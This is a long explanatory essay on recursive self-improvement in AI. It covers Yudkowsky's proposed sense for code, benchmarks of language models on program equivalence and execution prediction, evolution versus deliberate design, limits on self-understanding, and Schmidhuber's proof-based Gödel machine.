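| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The outputs agree on every row, which an AI could find out by running both programs on sample inputs. But the recursion does far more work because it keeps recalculating the same numbers. For example, it calculates F(2) three times on the way to F(5). The recursion makes 2F(n + 1) − 1 calls in total. At n = 30, that is 2,692,537 calls, while the loop takes 30 steps.

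The recursion and the loop also share a pattern of which numbers depend on which. We can draw this pattern as a diagram with an arrow from each Fibonacci number to the two numbers that add up to it, merging any repeats. For n = 5, the recursion gives a diagram of six numbers, F(0) to F(5). The loop gives the same diagram plus F(6), which it calculates in its last step and never uses. The two programs differ in their order of calculation, number of steps, memory use and nearly all of their text.

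Yudkowsky treats the two programs as the same algorithm, but most computer scientists would call them two algorithms for the same function, because the recursive one is impractically slow for large n. An AI trying to improve its own code would need to see that they compute the same function, which makes it safe to replace the recursion with the loop, and that the loop is faster, which makes the change worthwhile. The pawn analogy allows for this, since people who recognize a tilted pawn also see that it is tilted.

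The two programs also differ on some inputs. Given n = −3, the recursive version returns −3 and the loop returns 0. We can call them equivalent only because we know that nobody should ask for a negative place in the sequence, and we know this from the program's purpose, not its text.

### Why no method works on every program

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input. No procedure that always finishes can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of programs. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

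A perfect equivalence checker cannot exist, because we could use it to decide, for every program P, whether P stops, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this. Let A be a program that ignores its input, runs P, and then returns 0, and let B be a program that returns 0 immediately. If P stops, A and B always return the same thing, so they are equivalent. If P runs for ever, A never returns anything, so they are not equivalent.

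This doesn't rule out a codic modality, because Yudkowsky never wanted one that worked on every program. He thought a modality that analysed all possible code equally well would probably be a sign of a serious design error. In human vision, only the first layer, the light-sensitive cells, works on every possible image. The later layers rely on the world containing edges, surfaces and objects, and they can make little of random dots. A sense for code would similarly rely on regularities in the code it usually processes. He assigned any method that worked equally well on everything to deliberate reasoning.

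A sense can also be wrong, as optical illusions show, while the proof concerns a checker that is never wrong. But errors may matter more in code than in vision. In an online discussion of the 2002 paper, one commenter pointed out that every square foot of a wall is much the same, so the eye can safely discard most of the detail. In a program, a single changed bit can cause a crash or let in an attacker. Someone may recognise at a glance that a program is meant to find prime numbers, but checking that it does so correctly takes close inspection.

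In the Fibonacci loop, changing `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)` leaves a program that still looks like Fibonacci but returns 3 instead of 5 for n = 5. A sense that smoothed over small differences in the text would miss the mistake. Yudkowsky's idea of running code on sample inputs would catch it, because the outputs would be wrong nearly everywhere. Sampling does much less well against errors that appear only on rare inputs, including those hidden by an attacker. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI would mainly need to read code written by its own programmers, who are not trying to deceive it.

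Others argued about what the sense should perceive. One suggested that it should perceive the computation itself rather than the code, which is only one way of writing the computation down. Given the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, an AI might see directly how many moves it takes and that a non-recursive solution exists. Someone else replied that many such properties are undecidable or take impractically long to work out, whereas most of what the visual system does is quick and simple, like finding edges. Yudkowsky's own examples include both easy and hard properties. A missing check is often visible in a few lines, but it may take a proof to establish whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing.

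### Systems that learned to program without it

Nobody has built a codic modality by hand in the way Yudkowsky described. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to take off gradually, argued that the idea did not match the systems that had begun to write code. He said they were learning to program with styles and tools similar to people's, not through a new kind of perception. He also saw no sign that AI would pass human level in software engineering much earlier than in other fields, though the blind-painter argument implies it should.

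Christiano's point counts against the prediction that AI would need, or get, a special sense for code, but a network trained on large amounts of code might still develop something similar by itself. One way to find out is to test how well language models recognise when two programs do the same thing.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs are equivalent. Half of its 2,400 pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. One group of pairs came from programming contests, and the paper's example is a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 84.2% on the contest pairs and 78.0% overall. Renaming variables was the easiest change, and the best model scored 91.5% on it.

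Most of the errors were equivalent programs judged to be different. When both programs used CUDA, a language for graphics chips, o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the pairs that behaved differently but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The equivalent programs had very different structures because a compiler had rearranged one of them for speed. The model apparently mistook a large change in appearance for a change in behaviour, which is the error a sense for code should prevent. It could also miss small changes that mattered. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and introduced a bug by deleting an instruction that makes parallel processes wait for each other. The model still judged the programs equivalent.

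*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of solutions that people had written for contest problems in C++, Java and Python. A pair counted as equivalent if both solutions had passed all the tests, and as different if one had failed. When both programs were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the different ones. It had scored 97% on an older set of short programs with small automated changes. Its answers also varied considerably when the researchers repeated the same test. Some small models seemed to do well only because they nearly always judged the programs equivalent. Mistral-7B, for example, got every equivalent pair right but only 2% to 3% of the different ones. Both studies rely mainly on models from 2025 or earlier, so they may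 understate what newer models can do.

### Seeing or working it out

A sense should give its answer quickly, without a long chain of reasoning. Researchers can roughly test this in language models by comparing the answers a model gives when it must reply at once with those it gives after writing out intermediate steps.

*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five small automated changes to each of 418 short Python programs. Some changes, such as renaming a variable or rewriting one kind of loop as another, kept the program's behaviour the same, while others, such as swapping plus and minus, altered it. Asked whether the two versions were equivalent, Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, was right 88.02% of the time without written reasoning and 99.60% with it. Reasoning helped much more when the model had to name the change that had altered the behaviour,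 raising its score from 43.51% to 93.51%. After five changes, the score without reasoning on this task fell to 18.22%.

No model was good at listing all the changes in a possible order. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with 39.27%, and no model scored above 1.11% when there were five changes. A person could fully understand both programs and still fail this task.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked models to predict what a program would do without running it. They built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. For each program they chose an input that led to a shorter run and another that led to a longer one, and asked for the final output. On the longer run they also asked for the values of certain variables midway through a loop and just after it. In one case the loop repeats 1,002 times. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI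 model, scored as follows, with "minimal reasoning" as the lowest setting available:

| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables midway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The low scores in the right-hand column suggest that the model follows programs mostly by reasoning, not by anything like sight. Yudkowsky contrasts people, who reason about code, with an AI that perceives it. These models look more like the people in his comparison.

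However, the test requires more than a sense would have to provide. Someone who sees a ball thrown can tell roughly where it is going without listing its position at every moment. Yudkowsky's design would also form its picture by running the code, which Chen and colleagues did not allow. Outside such tests, a language model with access to a computer can write a short script that runs a function on a thousand random inputs and prints the results. This gives the model the same information as Yudkowsky's proposal would, but as more text to read.

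An experiment on Meta's Code World Model bears on the blind-painter argument. Chen and colleagues report that Meta trained the model on records of what Python programs do at each step. In a version with eight billion weights, adding these records raised the accuracy of its predictions about short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. If poor perception of code were the main limit on the model's programming, its programming should have improved too. But its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. This is one small model, and Meta trained it further between the two tests. A system that can run code may also gain little from predicting the result. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that better perception of code leads quickly to better programming.

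### Features learned inside a network

Whatever their answers, models might contain the layered features that Yudkowsky described. Yin et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared a model's activations for a piece of code before and after renaming the variables, and found that they stayed similar in the middle layers. The representations in those layers also depended little on the programming language, and details of syntax were harder to detect there than in earlier or later layers. Yin et al. conclude that the network turns the text into something closer to the program's logic and then back into valid code.

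This resembles Yudkowsky's design quite closely. He wanted layers that rise from the text to abstract features, and a process that also works in reverse so that an AI could imagine code. The network developed its layers, which nobody designed, because it had to predict and produce code that people had written. They probably work best on the kind of code that people write, as he expected of a real sense.

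A representation that survives a change of variable names captures only a weak form of sameness, and the Fibonacci pair would require much more. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Troshin and Chirkova found in 2022 that code models represented syntax and variable names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing. It also reports that Tahimic and Cheng found in 2025 that some directions in a model's activations predicted errors in code, but none predicted correctness. The paper's own result is more favourable, since linear probes found representations of programs inside models trained to work as coding agents. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the experiments on introspection found that a model's answers may make no use of information a probe can read. Such unused information would not satisfy Yudkowsky's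 rule that a sense has to serve the mind around it.

Language models appear to have learned some of the structure of a codic modality, and they use it when they write code. They have not shown the advantage expected from the blind-painter argument. They often fail to recognise what changed in a short program when they answer without reasoning. When they do reason, they go through the code in steps, as people do.

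Even a much better learned sense for code would cover only part of a language model's own design. It would help with the training program and the scaffold, but not with the weights. The scaffold is the ordinary program that prompts the model, gives it tools and checks its output.

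## Why understanding a design should beat blind search

A perfect sense for code would show an AI the structure of its program, but not which changes to make. The AI could make random changes and keep whatever works, which is roughly how evolution produced the human brain. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understood its own design could make improvements that evolution almost never reaches. His case for seed AI rests largely on this argument.

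### Evolution as a designer without intelligence

An engineer proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it works. Yudkowsky calls evolution "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Mutations alter DNA at its lowest level, one small piece at a time, and sexual reproduction shuffles the pieces at random. Natural selection then tests whole organisms, so a useful mutation can disappear because the animal carrying it had weak lungs. It also tests them only in the conditions they meet, whereas a bridge engineer can allow for heavier lorries in twenty years' time.

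Evolution succeeds anyway because it has had an enormous amount of time. But each generation provides only a limited amount of selection, which is divided among all the varying genes. Some genes control large-scale features, so one mutation can make coordinated changes to many parts of the body. Yudkowsky accepts that this helps but doesn't consider it a substitute for a designer's intelligence.

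Evolution can only build on parts that are already common, because each step has to give an immediate advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified eye that needs five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurs in 20% of the population, the chance of inheriting all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. Each part therefore has to spread through the species for some other reason before other parts can depend on it.

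The genetic code shows why blind search misses improvements that need many simultaneous changes. Cells read DNA in three-letter groups called codons. Each of the 64 codons either stands for one of 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or marks the end of a protein. Many codons are redundant. Six of them mean the amino acid leucine, for example. If one of the six came to mean a twenty-first amino acid instead, cells could make new kinds of protein. But a mutation that reassigned the codon would alter every protein whose gene contains it, and a complex organism would almost certainly die. To prevent this, other mutations would have to replace the codon with a synonym everywhere else in the genome at the same moment, which Yudkowsky says would take millions of replacements. A programmer who renames a function faces the same kind of problem and solves it with a single search-and-replace.

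Evolution has occasionally changed the genetic code where few genes depend on it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have their own tiny genome, and in humans they read one of the standard stop codons as an amino acid. This fits the argument, because a change that affects fewer places needs fewer other changes to go with it.

Yudkowsky concludes that "evolution never refactors its code", where refactoring means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. The genes that divide an embryo's brain into its three main regions still have recognizable counterparts in the head of a fruit fly. He expects the human brain to contain a huge number of small optimizations but to be much weaker in its overall organization, because most of it evolved before deliberate thought existed.

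### Edits that help only together

The same difficulty arises in ordinary software. Suppose a payroll program stores money in pounds, and storing whole pence instead would remove its rounding errors. To make the switch, a programmer has to change three routines: the one that reads salaries, the one that holds the tax threshold, and the one that prints payslips. Changing only one or two of them produces wrong payslips.

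Suppose a program makes random edits, and each try has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting each of the three. The chance of hitting all three at once is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. The search needs a million tries on average, and there is a 37% chance that it still has not succeeded after that many. If each edit improved the payslips by itself, the search could keep every success and look for the next one, so it would need about 100 tries for each edit, or 300 in all.

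If each of k edits has probability p of turning up on a given try, a blind search needs about 1/p^k tries when the edits help only together, and about k/p when each helps alone and the search looks for them one at a time.

| Edits needed | Tries if they help only together | Tries if each helps alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

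A programmer who notices that all three routines use the same unit of money can make the three edits without searching. One who understands the code only well enough to narrow each edit down to five candidates has 125 combinations to test instead of a million. But if the right edit for any routine is not among its five candidates, none of the 125 will work, so designers still have to test their ideas.

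Yudkowsky's theory of thought includes testing. He separates the processes that suggest thoughts from those that check them, and accepts that in some cases most of the useful intelligence lies in checking many suggestions. On this view, insight mainly improves trial and error by supplying better things to try.

The advantage of understanding a design over searching blindly depends on how long each test takes. At a millisecond each, a million tests take about 17 minutes, so blind search can be the sensible choice for a small routine with an obvious measure of success. At an hour each, they take 114 years. After a change to how an AI forms concepts, the AI may have to think for a long time before anyone can tell whether the change helped.

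Yudkowsky thinks that running artificial evolution on separate subtasks with clear measures of success would achieve somewhat more than an optimizing compiler does. But the individual steps would still be unintelligent, and he sees no reason for a project building an intelligence to leave that intelligence out of the search.

### What counts as understanding

In 1999, a correspondent on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky how he would make a program "understand" its source code, and what he meant by the word. He pointed to a section of his design notes on "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing". The 2002 paper gives a more developed answer, describing four increasingly strong kinds of "binding" between a model and the thing it models. An AI that models the payroll program can illustrate them.

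- In a sensory binding, parts of the model correspond to parts of the thing. The AI has one entry for the tax threshold and another for the routine that prints payslips.
- In a predictive binding, the model gives correct forecasts. Before the program runs, the AI can work out what a given salary will produce on the payslip.
- In a decisive binding, the model forecasts the results of several possible actions, and the AI picks the best. Given three ready-made versions of the tax routine, it chooses the one that will make the fewest rounding errors.
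- In a manipulative binding, the AI starts from the result it wants and invents actions that will bring it about. It wants exact payslips, traces the errors to the unit of money, and works out which routines to edit.

A claim of sensory binding is hard to check because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind. Forecasts are harder to fake because they can turn out wrong. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against reading too much into the suggestive names that programmers give to parts of their programs. Yudkowsky makes the point by replacing every name with a meaningless code such as G0025. If the program stores only links between names, nobody can then tell whether G0025 meant "hamburger" or "chair".

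Yudkowsky thinks that decisive binding is only practical when there are few options, such as twenty possible actions, because the AI has to model each one. A program is a string of characters, and the number of possible strings grows very quickly with length. There are about 8 billion strings of seven lower-case letters, and about 10^79 possible 40-character lines of code using the 95 characters on a standard keyboard. No AI could forecast the results of them all, so it needs some way to get from the goal to a few promising candidates. It might reason back from a known cause, analyse how the code's behaviour depends on its text, or try small changes and generalize from the ones that help. Yudkowsky lists all of these, so his account of understanding includes learning from experiment.

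His imaginary AI, Aisa, logs its own rules of thumb and illustrates how the bindings apply to a mind's model of itself. Aisa achieves the first binding when it notices that it is using a rule, and the second when it predicts which rule it will use and what the result will be. It achieves the fourth when it gives a subprocess more computing time because it expects useful ideas to follow.

Yudkowsky then asks whether Aisa is modelling itself or only a thing called Aisa. He recalls Douglas Lenat remarking that his later program Cyc knew that there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but not that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky answers that the difference lies in what the model is used for. If Aisa expects a similar AI, Aileen, to use a certain rule, it is only making a forecast, but a forecast that Aisa will use the rule depends partly on Aisa's own decision.

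The first step of a plan with several steps is worth taking only if the AI will go on to take the rest. Changing a program from pounds to pence takes three edits, and the first breaks the program until the other two are in place. An AI that rewrites its own code has a further problem, because the first edit may alter the AI that has to make the second. It can avoid this by working on a copy.

A mind can also have a process without having correct beliefs about it. Yudkowsky points out that his eyes would still detect edges even if his beliefs about edge detection were wildly wrong. An AI's beliefs about itself therefore need testing like any others, and the experiments on introspection in language models found many self-reports that failed such tests.

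### Four epochs of understanding

Yudkowsky divides the growth of an AI's understanding of code into four stages, which he calls epochs of holonic understanding. He explained on a mailing list in 2002 that the term "holonic" comes from Arthur Koestler's book *The Ghost in the Machine*.

In the first epoch, the AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. For example, it can replace a multiplication by eight with an instruction that shifts a binary number three places to the left, which gives the same answer and may be faster. Yudkowsky does not count this as real understanding.

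In the second epoch, the AI can change an algorithm while keeping to a simple idea of what the code is for. His example is a stack, a store in which the last item put in is the first to come out. A programmer can build one as an array, a row of neighbouring slots in memory with a counter that marks the top, or as a linked list, in which each item can be anywhere in memory and has a pointer to the item below it. The two have almost no code in common, but both return the most recent item first. An AI that understands this can swap one for the other and knows why it might want to. A linked list of eight-byte numbers takes about twice the memory of an array, because each number needs an eight-byte pointer, but it never has to move to a larger block of memory when it grows.

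In 2002, Yudkowsky thought no AI could work this out for itself. Current language models can explain the two kinds of stack, but they may be repeating programming textbooks in their training data. The equivalence tests described earlier are better evidence of whether models understand code, and the models tested were much less reliable when the two programs had very different structures.

In the third epoch, the AI can connect simple measures of how well it thinks to the algorithms responsible. Yudkowsky gives two such measures: how quickly the AI finds a concept that fits what it perceives, and how useful that concept turns out to be. If the AI has a million stored concepts and compares them one by one with what it sees, it will make about 500,000 comparisons on average before it finds the right one. A method that rules out half the remaining concepts with each question needs only about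 20 questions, because 2^20 is just over a million. But one wrong answer will exclude the right concept. For example, the AI might see a dog lying in long grass and wrongly answer that it has no legs. The second method is much faster but may return worse concepts, and the AI could trace both effects to the choice of method.

In the fourth epoch, the AI has a concept of intelligence as something the whole system produces, and can trace the connection down to its code. Yudkowsky compares this to writing. He can choose every key he strikes, but he cannot simply choose to write as well as Shakespeare. He has to work through intermediate qualities, such as correct spelling and the omission of needless words. Similarly, no single line of code sets an AI's intelligence. The AI has to connect an abstract idea of intelligence to what it observes of its own thinking, and connect those observations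 to its source code and stored data.

Suppose an AI notices that it often gives up on a question shortly before learning something that would have answered it, and it knows that its plans depend on such answers. It traces the problem to a routine that deletes open questions after a fixed time, then writes a new process that stores them and brings them back when related information arrives. A language model could not trace the problem to its cause in this way, because its weights are unexplained.

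Yudkowsky cautions that an invented algorithm is not necessarily a better one, and this applies to both the third and fourth epochs. The halving method, for example, might make mistakes that outweigh the benefit of its speed. An AI's inventions have to beat its programmers' work, so its first real improvements may come in parts of the system that nobody has had time to polish.

### Whether a mind can be too complex for itself

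Yampolskiy suggests that a system may need to be more complex than it can understand before it can improve itself recursively. He points out that a squirrel isn't smart enough to understand how a squirrel's brain works. If the intelligence needed to understand a mind grows exponentially with the mind's complexity, an AI that began by understanding itself completely could lose that ability as it improved. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, a name that recalls the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

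He presents this as a possibility and does not prove it. The squirrel is also a weak example, because squirrels don't understand mousetraps either.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI never has to understand all of itself at once. He says the related objection that self-modification is circular treats intelligence as one opaque block. In his view, a mind consists of many smaller processes that are nothing like the intelligence they add up to. The AI can work on its concept-retrieval process as it would on any other program. An early AI would start with small parts, and its programmers would tell it what each one is for and how to measure success. People also build airliners part by part, though no engineer understands every component.

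This works only if the design divides into parts that the AI can understand. In an October 2002 message, Yudkowsky himself wrote that systems which people can break down in this way are a "tiny subset" of those with the right kind of structure. A seed AI would start inside that subset, because people had written it. Later versions, written by the AI, might be harder to break down, even for the AI. It could restrict itself to designs it can understand, but it would then pass over better ones.

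In 2006, a correspondent raised a different doubt, suggesting that the top level of an intelligent system may be a module that "actually knows very little". If so, it is unclear which part of the mind would do the understanding. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the module knows little or merely does something simple. A simple process can still draw on a large store of knowledge elsewhere in the mind.

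Yampolskiy also describes an infinite regress. A system that simulates itself exactly needs all its memory for the simulation, which leaves none for recording the result. If it adds memory, the simulation has to include the new memory as well. This is a good argument against exact self-simulation, but redesign rarely requires simulating a system exactly. A programmer can convert the payroll program to pence without following each step it takes for ten thousand employees, and a compiler can translate its own source code without simulating its own execution.

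His last example is human programmers, who have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. The genome's size is not the obstacle. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimates that it contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a record of the brain's connections would take up about a million times as much space. The genome can be so much smaller, he argues, because it specifies processes that begin with random connections and then organize themselves. DNA is therefore more like the short program that trains a neural network than like a program whose routines each have a known purpose. The example shows that a mind can have access to its code without understanding it, but not that a mind couldn't understand a design built to be understood.

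### Improving what nobody understands

People often improve things without understanding them. Farmers turned a wild grass into maize without knowing about genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Recent progress in AI is another example. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that this progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends.

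Some of these cases involve more understanding than they seem to. Farmers could predict that large ears of maize tend to produce plants with large ears, and they chose their seed accordingly. They had what Yudkowsky calls a decisive binding, though they knew nothing about the mechanism.

Training a neural network is harder to classify as either insight or blind search. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the network's errors, then adjusts billions of weights together. Nobody needs to know what any weight does. Evolution has no equivalent calculation, since it makes random changes and then selects among the results.

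Training can still fail when edits help only in combination. If changing three weights reduces errors only when all three change by a large amount, calculating the effects of small changes won't reveal that improvement. In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks can learn any problem on which improvement is gradual enough for the available computing power. The success of language models suggests that gradual paths to complex abilities are much more common than a programmer would guess from editing source code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running.

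His argument therefore still holds for coordinated changes to a design, but much of the improvement in AI since 2002 has not required developers to understand the systems they produced. LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI has suggested that neural networks may find self-improvement much harder than systems built for it. That is plausible for a network trying to redesign its own weights by understanding them, but less so for one that works on its successor's training program.

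## Self-rewriting by proof in the Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. This rule is much stricter than the one developers follow when they train a neural network. They accept a change because tests show an improvement, often without knowing why. Schmidhuber named the program after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. A version of the design is also a chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2007 book that contains Yudkowsky's 2002 paper.

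### Two programs on one computer

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share a computer. One of them, the solver, deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for ways to rewrite the machine. The computer runs for T steps, and the machine's goal is a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to its prospects. Schmidhuber's main example is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end:

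u(s, Env) = E[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the computer's memory, Env is the state of the surroundings, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value given s and Env. Designers could choose a different goal, such as making the worst case as good as possible, provided they can write it as a formula.

The proof searcher runs many short programs called proof techniques. Each one tries to produce a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, and a proof that the rewrite is useful. Proof techniques cannot add invalid lines to a proof, because only a few built-in instructions can add lines, and these add only axioms (statements the machine starts with), consequences of earlier lines, or observations of the computer's own memory.

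The machine works as follows.

1. The solver works on its tasks while the searcher tries one proof technique after another.
2. A proof technique proposes a rewrite and builds up a proof line by line.
3. A checking instruction compares the last line with a fixed pattern, the target theorem, which states that the rewrite is worth making.
4. If the line matches and there is still time to act, the machine sets a single bit in memory, the switchbit, from 0 to 1.
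5. The rewrite takes control. It can replace the solver, the searcher, or both.

The machine can change even the rule that demands proof, if it first proves that it would do better without that rule. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a survey in which Schmidhuber summarises the design, mentions rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. In *Gödel Machines* he gives the example of a machine whose greatest possible reward comes from repeating one simple action for ever. It does best to delete most of its software and repeat the action as fast as it can.

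### What the machine knows at the start

All the machine's reasoning begins with its axioms, which the designers write. Schmidhuber lists six kinds.

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and action, and the value of each rewarding input.
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond. They can describe it exactly or give only a set of possible probability distributions.
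- Uncertainty axioms are the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics.
- Initial state axioms record the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own program.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

It may seem impossible for a program to contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to contain another description, and so on. Schmidhuber replies that a program can print its own text. The following line of Python does so:

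```python
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, and the program inserts the template into itself. The program needs only one stored copy of the template because it uses that copy twice, once as data and once as instructions. A Gödel machine can describe its initial code in the same compact way.

The machine can also use the results of experiments in its proofs. One built-in instruction reads part of memory and records its contents as a theorem, marked with the time. This helps because, as Schmidhuber notes, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output.

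### The target theorem

In slightly simplified notation, the target theorem is:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, starting the rewrite at time t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing with the present program, which would keep searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time.

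The right-hand side is the utility of leaving the program alone, which includes the chance that the searcher finds something better later. Suppose the searcher finds a modest speed-up that would delete the searcher, but would find a much better rewrite if it ran for another hour. The speed-up then has lower utility than waiting, so the target theorem is false for it, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

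This is why Schmidhuber claims that the machine avoids local dead ends. A program that makes one edit at a time and keeps only improvements could never switch the payroll program from pounds to pence. A Gödel machine can put all three edits in one rewrite and prove that they are worthwhile together, though it still has to find that rewrite.

Under Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem is nearly the same statement. According to Schmidhuber, one proof of the target theorem also covers all later rounds of self-improvement, because the first rewrite counts as useful only if it is useful given the later rewrites it makes possible.

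The theorem assumes that the designers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Contradictory axioms would let the machine prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite was useful. In practice the axioms must also be true. If they contain last year's tax threshold, for example, the machine may correctly derive that its best option is a faster program that calculates payslips incorrectly.

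"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. Making the rewrite must be better than waiting, given the axioms, the remaining time and the searcher that the designers installed, but the rewrite need not be the best possible program for the task. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

### When the proof costs more than it saves

Suppose a Gödel machine's goal is to produce 10,000 payslips in as few steps as possible. The solver needs 1,000 steps for each, so the job would take 10 million steps without any proof search. The designers give the solver and the proof searcher equal shares of the computer.

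After 3 million steps of its own, the searcher proves that a new payslip routine is worth installing. By then the solver has also used 3 million steps and produced 3,000 of the 10,000 payslips. The other 7,000 would take 7 million steps with the old routine. They would take 5.65 million with the new one, counting 50,000 steps to install it and 800 for each payslip, so the machine correctly switches. If, for simplicity, the rewrite also turns off the searcher, the whole job takes 11.65 million steps, including the 3 million spent searching. Without the search, the old routine would have finished the job in 10 million.

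| Payslips to produce | Steps without a search | Steps with the search and rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 11,650,000 |
| 18,250 | 18,250,000 | 18,250,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 83,650,000 |

This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which applies at the moment of the switch, when the search time has already been spent. If the searcher never finds a proof, the job takes 20 million steps, because half the computer's time goes to the search until the end. The machine could rewrite itself to spend less time searching, but it would have to prove that this was worthwhile, and finding that proof also takes time.

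Schmidhuber expects some proofs to be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and the machine has a long lifetime remaining, the proof only has to show that the rewrite saves more time than the short time needed to make it. The proof need not calculate the exact utility of making the change or of keeping the old code.

Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their probability, so short techniques get most of it. He proves that its running time is at most a constant multiple of the fastest suitable technique's. But the constant can be enormous. With 64 possible instructions, a given 20-instruction technique has a probability of 1 in 64^20, or about 1 in 10^36. The searcher may therefore use about 10^36 steps before that technique gets its first one, which would take a supercomputer running 10^18 steps a second about 40 billion years.

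Schmidhuber criticised earlier universal search methods for hiding slowdowns like this, and argued that a Gödel machine could remove them by rewriting its searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first useful proof. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

### Proof and insight compared

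A Gödel machine fits the wording of Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI fairly well, since it has a complete description of itself, can modify all of its software, and can improve the process that finds improvements. The two designs have different requirements for making a change.

| Question | Seed AI | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as knowing one's own code? | Understanding what each part is for and how it contributes to intelligence | Having axioms that state the code and hardware exactly |
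| What permits a change? | The AI's judgement that the change will help, supported by tests | A proof of the target theorem |
| How does uncertainty about the world enter? | Through concepts and expectations learned from experience | Through probability axioms and recorded observations |
| What happens if no proof exists? | The AI can act on weaker evidence | The program stays as it is |
| Who supplies the starting knowledge? | Programmers, who build the mind and then teach it | Designers, who write the axioms, the goal and both programs |

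Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine "self-aware" in the sense that all its behaviour is open to inspection and change. This is not understanding in Yudkowsky's sense, because the axioms could state every weight of a neural network without explaining what any of them does. The machine could change weights without such an explanation if it could prove that the change raised its expected reward, but it would have little to guide its search for the proof.

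A seed AI with good insight could narrow the search, but it might misjudge a change and install a harmful one. The Gödel machine avoids such mistakes by requiring proof, but it misses beneficial changes when it cannot prove their value. Schmidhuber plays down this drawback, writing that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people have made great progress with changes that nobody could prove useful in advance, for example in training neural networks.

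A Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite has a higher expected reward without being sure that it will succeed, just as statisticians prove theorems about uncertain processes. The difficulty is writing axioms that are true of a complicated world and strong enough to settle whether a rewrite raises expected reward. For example, no known theorem establishes whether a particular change to a training program will produce a better language model.

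### Improvements the machine cannot prove

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though the machine cannot prove it. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore such rewrites even with unlimited computing power, and that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it can never prove a target theorem.

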